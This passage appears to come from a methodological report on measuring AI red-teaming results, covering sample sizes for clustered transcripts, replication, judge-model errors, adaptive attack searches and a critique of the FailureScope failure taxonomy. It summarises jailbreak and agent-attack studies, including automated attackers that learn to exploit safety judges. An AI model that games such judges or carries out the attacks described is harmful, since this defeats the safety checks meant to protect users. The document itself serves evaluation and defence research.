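Many published analyses are far smaller than this. Repantis and colleagues used 115 to 160 questions per benchmark, half for finding patterns and half for checking them. They confirmed six patterns in the table-lookup test and none on two public benchmarks. In simulations of the same size, their procedure confirmed a true gap of 10 points less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. As they acknowledge, finding nothing on the two benchmarks does not rule out moderate differences.

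The procedure also requires a gap of at least 10 points in the second half. This minimum prevents evaluators from reporting trivial differences, but if the true gap is exactly 10 points, the measured gap will fall below the minimum about half the time, however many transcripts there are.

### When transcripts come in families

The formula assumes that every transcript gives independent information. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes, evaluators usually generate many prompts from a few templates, so the replies within each family tend to agree. Suppose each scenario, such as one story with one dangerous request, supplies m transcripts. The usual correction multiplies the required number by the design effect,

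design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between families:

ρ = variance between scenarios / (variance between scenarios + variance within them).

If ρ is 0, transcripts from the same scenario are no more alike than transcripts from different scenarios. Every transcript from a scenario has the same verdict when ρ is 1, so only the first is informative. If the overall failure rate is 20% and ρ is 0.2, a transcript has a 36% chance of failing given that another from the same scenario failed.

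With ten transcripts per scenario and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 293 transcripts become about 820. The table shows the effect on each plan for detecting 30% against 20%:

| Plan | Transcripts per group | Scenarios per group |
|---|---|---|
| one category, one transcript per scenario | 293 | 293 |
| one category, two per scenario | 352 | 176 |
| one category, ten per scenario | 820 | 82 |
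| three categories with Bonferroni, one per scenario | 391 | 391 |
| 25 categories with Bonferroni, one per scenario | 578 | 578 |
| 25 categories with Bonferroni, ten per scenario | 1,620 | 162 |

No matter how many times a scenario is run, its transcripts provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones, or five when ρ is 0.2. To test one category, the evaluator would therefore need at least 59 scenarios per group even with unlimited runs of each. If scenarios are much harder to write than to run, ten runs per scenario may still be sensible.

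The correlation varies widely between data sets, so it's risky to borrow a value from another one. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial machines, each rule produced about 45 questions and the correlation averaged 0.90. The design effect was about 40, which widened the interval for a model's accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation had almost no effect in data from Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, because the same prompt rarely appears twice. For agents, the correlation depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty and how consistently the agent behaves on each one (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025). An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a pilot with several runs of each scenario.

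The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ for the final analysis. The simplest method is to calculate one failure rate for each scenario and compare these rates between the groups with a t-test. The number of scenarios then determines the precision.

Suppose the replication has 30 scenarios inside the category and 30 outside, with ten transcripts each. The model fails on 87 of the 300 transcripts inside (29%) and on 60 of the 300 outside (20%). If the transcripts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 2 to 16 points. With ρ = 0.2, the interval is √2.8 ≈ 1.7 times as wide and runs from about −2 to 20 points. The first interval seems to confirm the category, but the second includes zero, so it is also compatible with no difference.

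### Levels of replication

A replication rules out only the explanations that depend on something the evaluator changed:

| What is new | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| replies to the old prompts | the model happened to fail on these prompts the first time |
| prompts | the old prompts had some peculiarity |
| testers | the failures come from one tester's style of attack |
| judge | the verdicts come from one judge's errors |
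| model version | the failure belongs to a single version |

Collecting new replies to the old prompts takes the least effort, but the result holds only for those prompts, and even small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) cites work in which adding medically irrelevant details to a popular medical benchmark's questions strongly affected performance. New prompts should therefore use new scenarios, not reword the old ones. The descriptions that Pope and colleagues tested also did somewhat worse outside the topic that had suggested them. After the reasoning training, for instance, their average AUC on the personality prompts was 0.74 on new prompts about the same topic and 0.69 on other topics.

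The evaluator should give new testers the frozen definition but not the old transcripts, which they might imitate. The same testers should write the prompts inside and outside the category. If experts wrote the prompts inside it and beginners wrote the rest, a difference in skill would look like a difference between categories. A program that writes attacks also counts as a tester, and it can have its own habits. The one Perez and colleagues trained put the word "invisible" in most of its questions.

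A new judge is useful only if it makes different errors from the old one. Asking the same judge again adds very little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found this in a panel drawn from seven model families. Human verdicts are a stronger check, and they can reverse a result. In Modarressi and colleagues' study, humans scored one group of abstracts higher on the theme of microeconomics, while Gemini scored the other group higher.

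Testing on another model, as in the leave-one-model-out check in *FailureScope*, shows whether the models share a weakness. If they don't, the failure may still be real in the original model.

When the judge, definition or model changes, the evaluator should check whether the difference has the same direction before comparing its size. Egami and colleagues make this point about measuring right-wing populism in American and British editorials. The two countries need different codebooks, so a score of 0.9 means different things in each, but researchers can still test whether populist editorials shift opinion in the same direction. The preprint's immigration study, for example, began with data from a 2000 telephone survey and added two online experiments in 2017, with different questions and new topics each time. In all three, people who learned of the man's violent past more often favoured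 harsher punishment or deportation.

Changing the prompts, judge and model all at once gives the strongest evidence if the category replicates, but if it doesn't, the evaluator can't tell which change was responsible. It is usually better to start by changing only the prompts.

### What a failed replication shows

Calling a replication "failed" whenever its p-value is above 0.05 confuses evidence that the gap is small with too little data to tell. Suppose a developer would act on a gap of 5 points or more, and the new failure rates are 22% inside the category and 20% outside. With 100 transcripts in each group, the 95% interval runs from −9 to 13 points, so the gap could still be zero or well above 5 points. With 1,500 in each group, the interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, which is good evidence that any gap is too small to matter to this developer.

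A precise null result counts against the category as written, but the cluster may still contain a real weakness that the definition missed. For example, the model may fail on stories told by a child but not on stories in general. The evaluator can look for such a pattern in the new transcripts and write a narrower definition, but those transcripts then become discovery data, so testing the new definition requires another set.

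A model update makes a failed replication harder to interpret. Suppose the old version failed on 30% of prompts in the category and 20% of others, while the new version fails on 20% of new prompts in both groups. The update may have fixed the weakness, the original gap may have come from the winner's curse, or the new prompts may be easier than the old ones.

To separate these explanations, the evaluator can send the same new prompts to both versions. If the old version still shows the gap and the new one does not, the update probably removed it. If neither shows it, the update was probably not responsible, and the original finding is in doubt. Comparing versions takes more transcripts than testing one, because the evaluator is estimating a difference between two differences. Detecting a change from a 10-point gap to none with 80% power takes about 540 transcripts in each of the four groups,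 nearly 2,200 in all, compared with about 590 for testing one version. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces this number if the versions tend to fail on the same ones.

The evaluator should also compare the failure rates themselves, because an update can make a model safer overall without removing a particular weakness. If the rate falls from 30% to 15% on prompts in the category and from 20% to 10% on other prompts, the gap halves from 10 points to 5, but the model still fails 1.5 times as often on prompts in the category as on the others.

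If the developer has withdrawn the old version, nobody can run this comparison. The new results still show how the new version behaves, but not whether the original failure mode was real. An evaluator who expects an update should run the replication while the old version is still available.

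## How judges and data collection produce false failure categories

A failure category can pass a valid test on new transcripts and still not describe the model, because the results also depend on the judge and the testers. If the judge makes the same mistakes on the new transcripts, or the testers search in the same places, a false category will replicate as reliably as a true one.

### A judge that misreads one style of reply

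Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts, whatever the subject. Its safe replies about weapons have a distinctive style, because they explain at length why the request is dangerous. The judge model flags every real failure, but it also wrongly flags 30% of the safe replies in this style and 5% of all other safe replies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the failure rate that a judge will report on average:

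reported rate = true-positive rate × true failure rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true failure rate).

The true-positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. With 2,000 replies of each kind, the formula gives:

| | Replies about weapons | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
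| Safe replies flagged by mistake | 570 | 95 |
| Reported failures | 670 (33.5%) | 195 (9.75%) |
| Share of reported failures that are real | 15% | 51% |

The reported rate is more than three times as high for weapons, although the model is equally safe on both. None of the earlier tests can detect this error, because they all rely on the judge's verdicts being correct. A replication using the same judge and only about 46 replies per group would have an 80% chance of confirming the false category.

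Clustering only the failures makes the false category more prominent. If one reply in ten is about weapons, these replies make up 28% of the reported failures. They also share a vocabulary, so they will probably form their own cluster, with a name such as "gives information about weapons".

A fix that appears to work would not expose the mistake. If the developer trains the model to refuse more briefly, the judge may treat the new refusals like any other reply. The reported rate would then fall from 33.5% to 9.75% while the true rate stayed at 5%. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes this risk in programs that automatically improve the software around an agent. These programs read failed runs, propose changes and keep the ones that reduce observed failures, without checking whether each change was warranted.

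### How judges err in practice

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a pattern similar to the one in the table. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions, and used an automatic scorer to flag replies that made unsupported claims. On 288 replies, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are real failures with the share of real failures that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.) Yet its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. These differences were not statistically significant, so the true spread may be smaller.

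A second check, on matched replies, gives stronger evidence. In the scorer's ratings, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a message expressing confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. When another language model rated the same replies, the gap was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's gap was 7.0 points larger, with an interval for the difference of 1.3 to 12.8. Neither set of ratings is the ground truth, but most of the apparent effect depended on which one Crayton used.

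*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which sees only the reply, flagged 40 replies from Llama-3. The annotator considered 34 of these safe, including 32 refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Clustering the 40 flagged replies could easily produce a "weapons" category that consists almost entirely of refusals.

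Judge errors can also hide a real category. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 failures that the annotator found. Fourteen of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Misinformation therefore made up more than half of the failures the annotator found, but an evaluator using this classifier would see little of it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger human audit of 6,642 replies that an initial judge had flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Their accuracy also varied with the attack, the model and the subject. These figures do not apply to transcripts in general, because the audit left out the many plain refusals that the initial judge had not flagged. But evaluators who cluster only failures are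 working with the same kind of flagged replies.

A judge's errors can also make one model appear to have a special weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, an error they rarely made with other models.

### When definitions of success differ

Two evaluators can disagree about a category without either making an error. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator model. Some evaluators count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others require that the output could plausibly cause harm. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as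 successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

Definitions of agent failure differ on whether the agent has to carry out the harmful action. ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that between 5% and 28% of ASB's scored successes include a refusal. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) counts even a stated intention to run a malicious command as a success, and checks separately whether the command ran. Transcripts in which the agent announces the command but never runs it could form a failure category under that definition, but would contain no failures under a definition that requires an effect.

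When a request counts as a failure if any of several attempts succeeds, a failure category can appear just because testers made more attempts on some requests. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. For the first method, a request counted as a success if the judge passed the best of 392 replies, while the second method had one reply per request. If a model fails 1% of the time, 392 independent replies have a 98% chance of including at least one failure.

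Uneven testing can create a false failure category within a single exercise. Suppose the model fails on 5% of attempts on every subject, but testers try each fraud request 20 times and each medical request three times. If one failure is enough to count, they will succeed on 64% of the fraud requests and 14% of the medical ones. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the failure rate per attempt, and can check whether the definition of failure affects the results by applying two definitions to the same transcripts.

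### Checking the verdicts

The easiest way to check a judge is to have a second judge label the same attempts. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used one model as both attacker and judge, then had a model from another company rejudge 178 of the attempts. The two judges agreed 92.1% of the time on whether harm had occurred.

High agreement across all replies is reassuring about the overall rate, but it is weak evidence about any one category. If one reply in ten were about weapons, the judge in the weapons example would agree with perfect verdicts on 93% of all replies, but on only about 72% of weapons replies, compared with 95% of the rest. The evaluator should therefore report agreement inside and outside the category separately.

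Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which safety judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Disagreement between judges is more informative. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates from two judges differed by about 30% for two of the models tested, so at least one judge must have been far off or used a different definition.

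To check the judge, the evaluator should draw random samples of flagged and unflagged replies, both inside and outside the category, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The unflagged replies show whether the judge misses failures. In the weapons example, people would find about 15 real failures among 100 flagged replies on weapons and about 51 among 100 other flagged replies. Multiplying each group's reported failure rate by the share of its flagged replies that are real failures gives 5% in both groups, so replies on weapons don't fail more often than the others.

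Human raters also make mistakes and disagree. *STAR* (2024) cites earlier work in which raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Wan and colleagues note that annotators may accept a fabricated historical claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible if they cannot check it. It therefore helps to have at least two people read each reply and to have a written definition of failure.

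If reading every reply is too expensive, the evaluator can correct the reported rates. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models, solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

For weapons, this gives (0.335 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.05, which is the true rate. The evaluator must measure the judge's errors separately in each group. If one reply in ten is about weapons, the overall false-positive rate is 7.5%. Using that figure for both groups gives corrected rates of 28.1% and 2.4%, which widens the false gap from 24 points to 26. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the same danger in comparisons between models, where using one set of error rates for both can reverse the result.

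The correction also requires many labelled replies. When Crayton applied it with 48 per prompt condition, an 11.3-point gap shrank to 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to 20. Rating the compared replies directly gave a much more precise estimate.

An agent's execution logs record which commands ran and what changed, so in many cases they can show whether an attack succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked equal numbers of judged successes and failures against the execution logs. They agreed with one judge in 94% of cases and with another in 98%. Every disagreement was a "success" in which the required effect had not occurred, so about 12% of the first judge's sampled successes and 4% of the second's were false. Logs are less useful when the harm is in the text itself, such as instructions for making a poison.

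### Transcripts that depend on the search

Even if every verdict is correct, red-team transcripts are not a random sample of a model's behavior, because testers choose what to try and usually return to whatever has worked.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of an automated attacker under different settings, with 10,000 attempts each. The first run explored more widely and produced 1,552 successes. The second concentrated more aggressively on what had already succeeded and produced 4,500. Zymet and colleagues clustered the successful queries using HDBSCAN with the same settings, and found 14 clusters for the first run and 24 for the second. Both runs attacked the same model, but someone who saw only the cluster counts might think they came from two models, one with many more kinds of weakness.

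Zymet and colleagues attribute the extra clusters to the larger number of successes, which could also explain why *ProbeLLM* found more clusters for models with higher error rates. With a minimum cluster size of 15, a theme that makes up 0.5% of the successes would have about eight members in the first run, too few to form a cluster, and about 22 in the second. The aggressive run succeeded with fewer distinct queries (1,052 compared with 1,321), so its extra clusters did not come from a wider range of requests. Its clusters were narrower and covered similar kinds of harm, but concentrated more on medicine and health.

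Adaptive collection can also amplify a judge's errors. Suppose an attacker repeats each kind of request in proportion to how many failures the judge reported for it. In the weapons example, weapons requests would rise from 10% to 28% of attempts in the next round, and from 28% to 57% of reported failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear increase in human ratings of the replies' harmfulness as automated attacks progressed, which suggests that some attacks learn to exploit the judge.

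An evaluator can separate the effects of the model from those of the search by choosing a list of subjects in advance and making the same number of attempts on each, regardless of earlier results.

### What the testers were told to look for

The instructions given to red-teamers also influence what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from open requests for any bad behaviour to a single named risk. They then adapted instructions from five real exercises to name one type of harm (autonomy, physical or psychological) at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One automated attacker used these versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models.

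The kind of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. Changing the harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model by a factor of 1.31. At a success rate of 17%, which is close to the average, these factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%.

The effect of naming a more specific harm varied. Against GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions described physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they named a specific harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate across the five models. Instructions with examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% compared with 14.4%), but the two groups came from different exercises and may have differed in other ways. Because the attacker was a language model and a single judge gave all the verdicts, the effects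 could be larger or smaller with human testers.

The make-up of a red team and its instructions can also affect which risks an exercise covers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *STAR* notes that most red-teaming uses English and that many teams lack demographic diversity, although people's backgrounds influence what they judge to be harmful. If all the testers share a background, a missing category may mean only that none of them thought to look for it.

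The evaluator should store the tester's ID and instructions with each transcript. If most of a category's transcripts come from one tester or one set of instructions, a different group should repeat the test with broader instructions.

### Clustering only the successful attacks

When evaluators cluster only the successful attacks, the size of a cluster depends on both how often testers tried that kind of attack and how often it worked:

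failures in the category = attempts in the category × failure rate.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on three subjects:

| Subject | Attempts | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical advice | 800 | 80 | 62% | 10% |
| fraud | 150 | 30 | 23% | 20% |
| privacy | 50 | 20 | 15% | 40% |

A report based only on the failures would list medical advice as the main weakness, although the model fails four times as often on privacy. Zymet and colleagues' clusters have the same limitation. Their table of leading themes gives each theme's share of successful attacks but not the number of attempts, so it doesn't show where the model is weakest.

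The remedy is to keep the transcripts of failed attacks, in which the model behaved safely, and sort them into the same categories. If there are too many, a random sample is enough. In the first run of Zymet and colleagues, 8,448 of the 10,000 attempts failed. Keeping a random one in ten of these and counting each as ten would give a good estimate of the number of attempts on each common theme.

A high failure rate under attack does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that few of the 15 red-teamers interviewed said they drew on research about users when deciding which harms to test. The evaluator can estimate how common a category is in practice by applying its fixed definition to a random sample of ordinary conversations. If none of 3,000 conversations belongs to the category, its share of ordinary use is probably below 0.1%.

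Judge errors matter more in ordinary conversations, because real failures are rarer. If the model fails in one conversation in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, about 98% of the flagged conversations will actually be safe. Evaluators should therefore have people check the flagged conversations before reporting a rate. A category that almost never occurs in ordinary use can still be dangerous if a determined attacker can exploit it. Evaluators should report such a category as a weakness under attack and give the number of attempts it took to find.

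## An examination of one published failure taxonomy

*FailureScope* (June 2026) reports a significance test for its failure clusters, and others can repeat the analysis using its released data and code. The test has the flaws described earlier and gives little support for the clusters. A separate experiment in the paper gives better evidence, but for a narrower claim.

### From test results to 25 clusters

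The study started with 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction following. A filter kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four frontier models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) had failed. The clustering used the pass/fail results of 18 models on these tasks.

The pipeline represented each task as a vector with two parts, its pass/fail results and an embedding of its text. It scaled both parts to the same length, then multiplied the pass/fail part by 0.9 and the embedding by 0.1. Squared distances depend on the squares of these weights, so the text has only about 1% of the influence on them (0.01 out of 0.82). The clusters therefore mostly group tasks that the same models fail, whatever the tasks are about.

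Principal component analysis reduced each list to 30 numbers, HDBSCAN clustered them, and a further step split large clusters. This gave 25 clusters. GPT-5.4 read the five tasks nearest each cluster's centre and then named the cluster.

Comparing failure rates between clusters is circular because the clustering used the verdicts. For example, Llama-2 7B failed every task in a cluster of word problems about people's ages and GPT-5.4 failed none, but that difference helped to form the cluster.

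### What the silhouette score measures

The paper measures the quality of its clusters by their average silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, defined for each item as

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

Here a is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster. To find b, we calculate the item's average distance to the members of each other cluster and take the smallest of these averages. A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

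The 25 clusters have an average silhouette score of 0.119. A task has this score if the nearest other cluster is about 14% farther away than its own. A common rule of thumb calls an average above 0.7 strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak. *FailureScope* describes its clusters as strongly cohesive, but their average is below all three thresholds. High scores are harder to reach with many features, so the low average alone does not show that the clusters are worthless.

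High scores can mislead too. In one of Rousseeuw's examples, seven identical items and one distant outlier score 0.88. Splitting the 100 replies to a single request into two groups near their average length gives a score of about 0.55, although the replies form one group.

### Why the permutation test was almost certain to reject

The permutation test in *FailureScope* kept every task's cluster label, shuffled each model's results among the tasks, and recalculated the silhouette score. The score averaged −0.085 over 1,000 shuffles and never reached the observed 0.140, so the p-value is about 0.001. (The observed score differs from the published 0.119, so the labels, features or distances in the test can't have been exactly those behind the published figure.)

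Suppose instead that 18 models pass or fail every task by the toss of a coin, and we ask for two clusters. The tightest split roughly separates the tasks that one model passes from those it fails. Two tasks in the same cluster then differ on average in 8.5 of their 18 results, and two tasks in different clusters differ in 9.5. The silhouette score is about (9.5 − 8.5) / 9.5, or 0.11. If we keep the cluster labels and shuffle the results, all pairs differ in about 9 results and the score falls to about 0. With 1,253 tasks, almost no shuffle would score near 0.11, so this test would give coin tosses a p-value of 0.001 as well.

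With 25 clusters the shuffled scores are even lower, because b is the smallest of 24 average distances. After shuffling, a task is about equally far from every cluster, but the average distances still differ slightly by chance. If they typically vary by 4% or 5%, the smallest will be about 9% below a, which is enough to explain the average score of −0.085.

One practical argument for fixed labels is that HDBSCAN may find a different number of clusters in each shuffled data set, or none, which makes the scores hard to compare. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, avoid this by using algorithms that accept a fixed number of clusters. They recluster every simulated data set and compare its silhouette score with the real data's score for the same number of clusters.

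In their analysis of a survey of 17,430 Americans' finances, the raw silhouette score was highest for two clusters, but simulated data without groups scored about as well with two clusters. Three and eight clusters stood out most compared with the simulations.

### Difficulty as a rival explanation

The test has a second problem, which reclustering would not fix. Shuffling each model's results separately preserves that model's pass rate but makes every task about equally hard. In the real data, many models fail the same hard tasks, so the test can reject its null hypothesis just because some tasks are harder than others.

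The table gives rough silhouette scores for three hypothetical sets of results, each divided into two clusters. In the second set, every model fails 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. In the third set, half the models fail 80% of one kind of task and 20% of the other, while the rest do the opposite.

| What lies behind the results | Original data | Shuffled, old labels | Shuffled, reclustered | Shuffled with difficulty preserved, reclustered |
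|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin tosses | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| easy and hard tasks | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| two kinds of task that defeat different models | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Comparing the original data with the old labels rejects the null hypothesis in all three rows. Reclustering removes the false finding for coin tosses. Only the last comparison distinguishes the third row from the second.

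The same problem arises in other tables of zeros and ones. In *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization*, Gionis, Mannila and colleagues (2006) constructed two data sets in which the same two attributes occurred together in 60 of 120 rows, when independence would give about 53. They generated 1,000 random versions of each with the same row and column totals. In the random versions of the first data set, the pair occurred together 52.4 times on average and never 60 times, so the association was real. In the second data set, the pair occurred together only in rows that contained almost every attribute. Its random versions averaged 63.2, so 60 was slightly fewer than expected. Similarly, two models that both fail the hardest tasks may share no particular weakness.

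Some of the paper's clusters look like levels of difficulty. In a separate study of multi-turn conversations, it describes the largest cluster as tasks that every model fails and another as tasks that every model passes.

### Missing results and other choices

Twelve of the 18 models have results on only three of the six benchmarks, and 55.2% of the entries in the table of tasks and models are missing. The pipeline fills each gap with the model's average result. If the same twelve models never attempted two tasks, those tasks have identical entries for all twelve, which makes them more likely to be clustered together regardless of the models' performance. The appendix lists failure rates for nine clusters, and in three of them, the four older models shown had attempted no tasks.

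The appendix also compares ways of filling the gaps:

| Value used for a missing result | Clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| the model's average (published version) | 25 | 0.119 |
| the task's average | 10 | 0.775 |
| zero | 10 | 0.774 |
| one half | 14 | 0.680 |
| gaps left unfilled | 13 | 0.562 |

To its credit, the study did not choose the highest-scoring version here. But the number of clusters and their apparent quality depend heavily on a choice about missing data, and the high scores may largely reflect which models attempted which tasks. Hennig and Lin had a similar problem with the daily doses of methadone patients who sometimes missed appointments. They gave their simulated patients the same patterns of missed days as the real ones, so those patterns could not make the real data look more clustered than the simulated data.

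Silhouette scores also guided some of the tuning. In its study of attacks on agents, for instance, *FailureScope* uses three groups because they score 0.71, compared with 0.46 for two and 0.62 for four. A fair test would use silhouette scores to choose the number of groups again in every shuffled data set.

The paper's stability check covers only the last part of the pipeline, because it kept each task's numerical representation fixed. The original stability check on the biotypes of depression also left out the earlier steps. When the paper resampled the tasks 50 times, it found almost the same clusters each time, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99 (1 means identical clusterings and about 0 means chance agreement). But a second run of the pipeline gave 23 clusters instead of 25.

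### Failures that may come from the scoring

At least one of the four frontier models failed 491 of 500 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and 455 of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the "Business Governance" cluster, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet failed all of them, while the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%.

The filter favours tasks that frontier models fail, but it removed only 45 of the 500 MMLU questions, so it explains little of this gap. A scoring error seems more likely. The study ran the newer models itself and took the older models' results from a public leaderboard. If its scorer misread the format of the newer models' answers, those models would all appear to fail the same questions, and the questions would form a clear cluster.

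Other figures conflict with the filter, which should have kept only tasks that at least one frontier model failed. In a cluster on scientific reasoning, each of the four frontier models failed 2% of the tasks, so at most 8% of the tasks could have met that condition. Anyone who uses the taxonomy should first read a sample of the recorded failures and check that the answers were really wrong.

### Predicting a model's failures without its results

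The better evidence comes from leaving out one model at a time. The pipeline rebuilds the taxonomy from the other 17 models, predicts which clusters the missing model will often fail in, and compares the predictions with that model's results. The AUC is 0.88 for predictions based on the most similar remaining model and 0.74 for a majority vote. The AUC is the chance that a cluster where the model often fails ranks above one where it does not.

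This avoids the main circularity. It is good evidence that models share patterns of recorded failure on these tasks, and it could help an evaluator decide where to look first in a new model.

The prediction result is weaker evidence for the 25 clusters themselves. If both predictions use the same clusters, the gap between 0.88 and 0.74 shows the benefit of consulting a similar model, not of the taxonomy. Repeating the prediction with tasks grouped only by difficulty would test the taxonomy more directly. The 18 models also include close relatives, such as three sizes of Llama-2, so when one is left out, the others in its family remain. Leaving out whole families would be a harder test. Scoring errors shared across models would also raise the AUC, because one model's wrong scores would predict another's.

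The tasks do not change either. The experiment shows that the old clusters are informative about a new model, but it does not show that they are informative about new tasks.

A second result partly reflects how it was measured, which makes it weaker evidence for the taxonomy than it seems. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the study ranked a model's weak areas with a Kendall's τ of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1. The areas being ranked are the taxonomy's own clusters, and according to the study, a reliable estimate needs at least three tasks in each. Fifty random tasks leave many of the 25 clusters with fewer than three, so spreading the tasks across the clusters would help with almost any grouping whose failure rates differ.

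### Small clusters in multi-turn conversations

*FailureScope* also clustered 363 multi-turn tasks by the results of five models, and found six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92. This score is less impressive than it looks because five pass/fail results allow only 32 patterns, and many tasks therefore have identical results. Clusters of identical results score close to 1 whatever caused the failures.

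One of the six clusters contains ten tasks that DeepSeek-v3.2 always passed and that the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time. The paper rightly treats this cluster only as a lead for a larger study. About 160 of the 363 tasks are outside the two clusters in which every model fails or every model passes. If every model had a 50% chance of passing each of these tasks, we would expect about five that only DeepSeek passed (160/32).

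The paper is less careful about a cluster of 11 tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the other models 85% to 100%. It calls this difference a real signal because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the intervals it prints, 40.0% to 91.5% and 74.1% to 100%, do overlap. If Sonnet failed eight of the 11 tasks and another model failed all 11, even an ordinary exact test, which ignores the clustering, would give a p-value of about 0.2.

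An evaluator could test both clusters with the study's existing data, which include five runs of every model on each task. The evaluator could form the clusters from three runs and compare failure rates in the other two, much as one can cluster first replies and test second ones.

### When the judge and the execution record disagree

The paper's firmest finding comes from comparing a judge model's verdicts with a record of what agents did in 630 simulated attacks, and it does not depend on clustering. The attacks combined three kinds of attack with three models. For one kind, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but the record shows that the agents had only described the harmful action and never carried it out.

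The true success rate could be as high as about 3% for the two models with 90 runs each, and about 10% for the third, which had 30. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have concluded that all three models were highly vulnerable to this attack.

The judge also undercounted successes. For the other two kinds of attack, it reported none against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the record shows success in 30% and 13% of runs. A correction that assumed the judge always overcounts would have made these figures less accurate.

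The paper groups the nine combinations of attack and model into three profiles. The grouping adds little to the table of results because there are only nine points and the number of groups was chosen for its silhouette score.

### Three analyses that would test the taxonomy

The appendices cover HDBSCAN settings, ways of filling gaps, sampling plans and cluster names, but include none of the three analyses below. The first two need only the released data.

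The first is to repeat the permutation test and recluster every shuffled table. For each table, the evaluator would fill the gaps again, rerun every later step, including any tuning, and record the new silhouette score. These scores would show whether the published score exceeds what the pipeline produces from noise. Before starting, the evaluator should decide what score to record if HDBSCAN finds fewer than two clusters.

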